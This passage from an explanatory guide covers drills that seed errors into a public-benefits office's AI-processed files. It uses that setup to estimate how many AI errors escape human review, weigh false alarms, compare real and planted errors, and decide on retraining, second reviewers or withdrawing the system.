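The most serious risk is that a planted error escapes the test and harms someone. The office should keep a list of the files with planted errors outside the AI system, test the block on letters beforehand and account for every file at the end of the day. Even if the block works, it can delay an applicant's payment. Using copies of closed files avoids both problems but makes the test somewhat less realistic. It is the better choice wherever the office can't guarantee that the block will work.

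### Calculating how many errors escape

Suppose reviewers catch 26 of 40 seeded errors, or 65%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 78%. If the AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 outputs, it makes 200 errors, and the number that escape is:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.35 = 70

Based on the interval for the catch rate, the number is between about 44 and 100. Estimating the catch rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 350 seeded errors. The interval is also valid only if the results are independent. If just two reviewers checked all 40 errors, or if all the errors were misread scans, the office would know less about its other staff and other kinds of error than the interval suggests.

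The error rate is also uncertain. If the 2% came from an audit of only 200 outputs, anywhere from 18 to 175 errors could escape, even with a catch rate of exactly 65%. In this case, the office would learn more from checking additional AI outputs than from planting additional errors.

A catch rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who flagged every output would catch every error. The drill should therefore also include correct outputs. The table compares the original result with a hypothetical second drill after a stern warning.

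| | First drill | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 65% | 80% |
| Right outputs wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Errors escaping per 10,000 outputs | 70 | 40 |
| False alarms per 10,000 outputs | 490 | 1,470 |

The reviewers catch more errors after the warning only because they flag more files. Their ability to tell files with errors from files without them, measured by d′ in signal detection theory, falls slightly, from about 2.0 to 1.9. If each missed error wastes ten hours and each false alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve, the 30 extra catches save 300 hours, but the 980 extra false alarms take up about 327.

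False alarms can also lead to wrong decisions. If reviewers override the right output in a tenth of the original 490 false alarms, they add 49 wrong decisions to the 70 escaped errors.

### Why real errors may be harder to catch

Planted errors tend to be clear-cut, such as an altered figure, because whoever plants them has to know they are wrong. Real errors can be ambiguous or involve omissions. In Litvak's test, the only planted errors that every AI reviewer missed were omissions. It is not known how closely the test's planted errors resembled those in real psychology papers, and the same doubt applies to most drills.

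Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. An office that adds 40 errors to 2,000 files that already contain 40 doubles the error rate during the drill. The measured catch rate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A blind audit can check whether reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones. With a 2% error rate, the AI would make about 20 errors in 1,000 files, and reviewers with a 65% catch rate should miss about seven. If the audit finds 14, the reviewers are probably catching only about 30% of real errors. The office should then replace its seeded errors with copies of the ones the audit found.

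### What a result should trigger

The office should decide before the drill how it will respond to each possible result, because a disappointing one is easy to explain away afterwards. The right response depends on where oversight failed.

| Result | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff miss one kind of error despite having the evidence | They don't know what to look for | Retrain them on real examples, or add a specific check |
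| Staff catch errors on quiet days but miss them on busy ones | They have too little time | Give each person fewer files |
| Staff notice errors but let them through | They lack authority, or fear the consequences | Change who can override or stop the system |
| Careful reviewers still miss errors that could do serious harm | One check is not enough | Add an independent second check for those cases |
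| The office makes more wrong decisions with the system than without it | Oversight can't make up for the system's faults | Restrict or withdraw the system |

Retraining is the easiest response to arrange, but its effect is hard to confirm. If staff catch 26 of 40 errors before training and 32 of 40 afterwards, the difference could be due to chance. The office would need about 135 seeded errors in each drill to have a good chance of confirming an improvement of that size. If a larger drill shows no improvement, managers should address workload or screen design before repeating the training.

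Reducing the volume gives people time, but it costs money or creates a backlog. Switching to an AI system that needs less review might help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An office choosing between suppliers should therefore compare how much review each system needs as well as its accuracy.

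If a second reviewer also caught 65% of errors, independently of the first, the number missed would fall from 70 to about 25. In practice it will fall by less, because the second reviewer is more likely to miss an error that the first one missed. The second reviewer should work from the payslips without seeing the first decision. The AI Act requires something similar for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

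Using a second AI system to choose which files people check is cheaper, but it can leave errors in the remaining files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases and corrected every real error among them, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When staff corrected only 60% of those errors but also did ordinary reviews of other cases, 24 met it. These results depend on assumed detection rates, but they suggest keeping some checks that do not rely on AI flags.

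To decide whether to withdraw the system, the office has to compare the error rate with the system in use to the error rate when caseworkers decide by hand. In the worked example, 70 escaped errors and 49 wrong overrides make 119 wrong decisions per 10,000, or about 1.2%. If caseworkers get 2% wrong by hand, the office has reason to keep the system while it improves the checks. If they get 0.5% wrong, the office should withdraw the system or limit it to the files where it does better than they do, unless the time saved allows enough extra checking to bring the error rate down to 0.5%.
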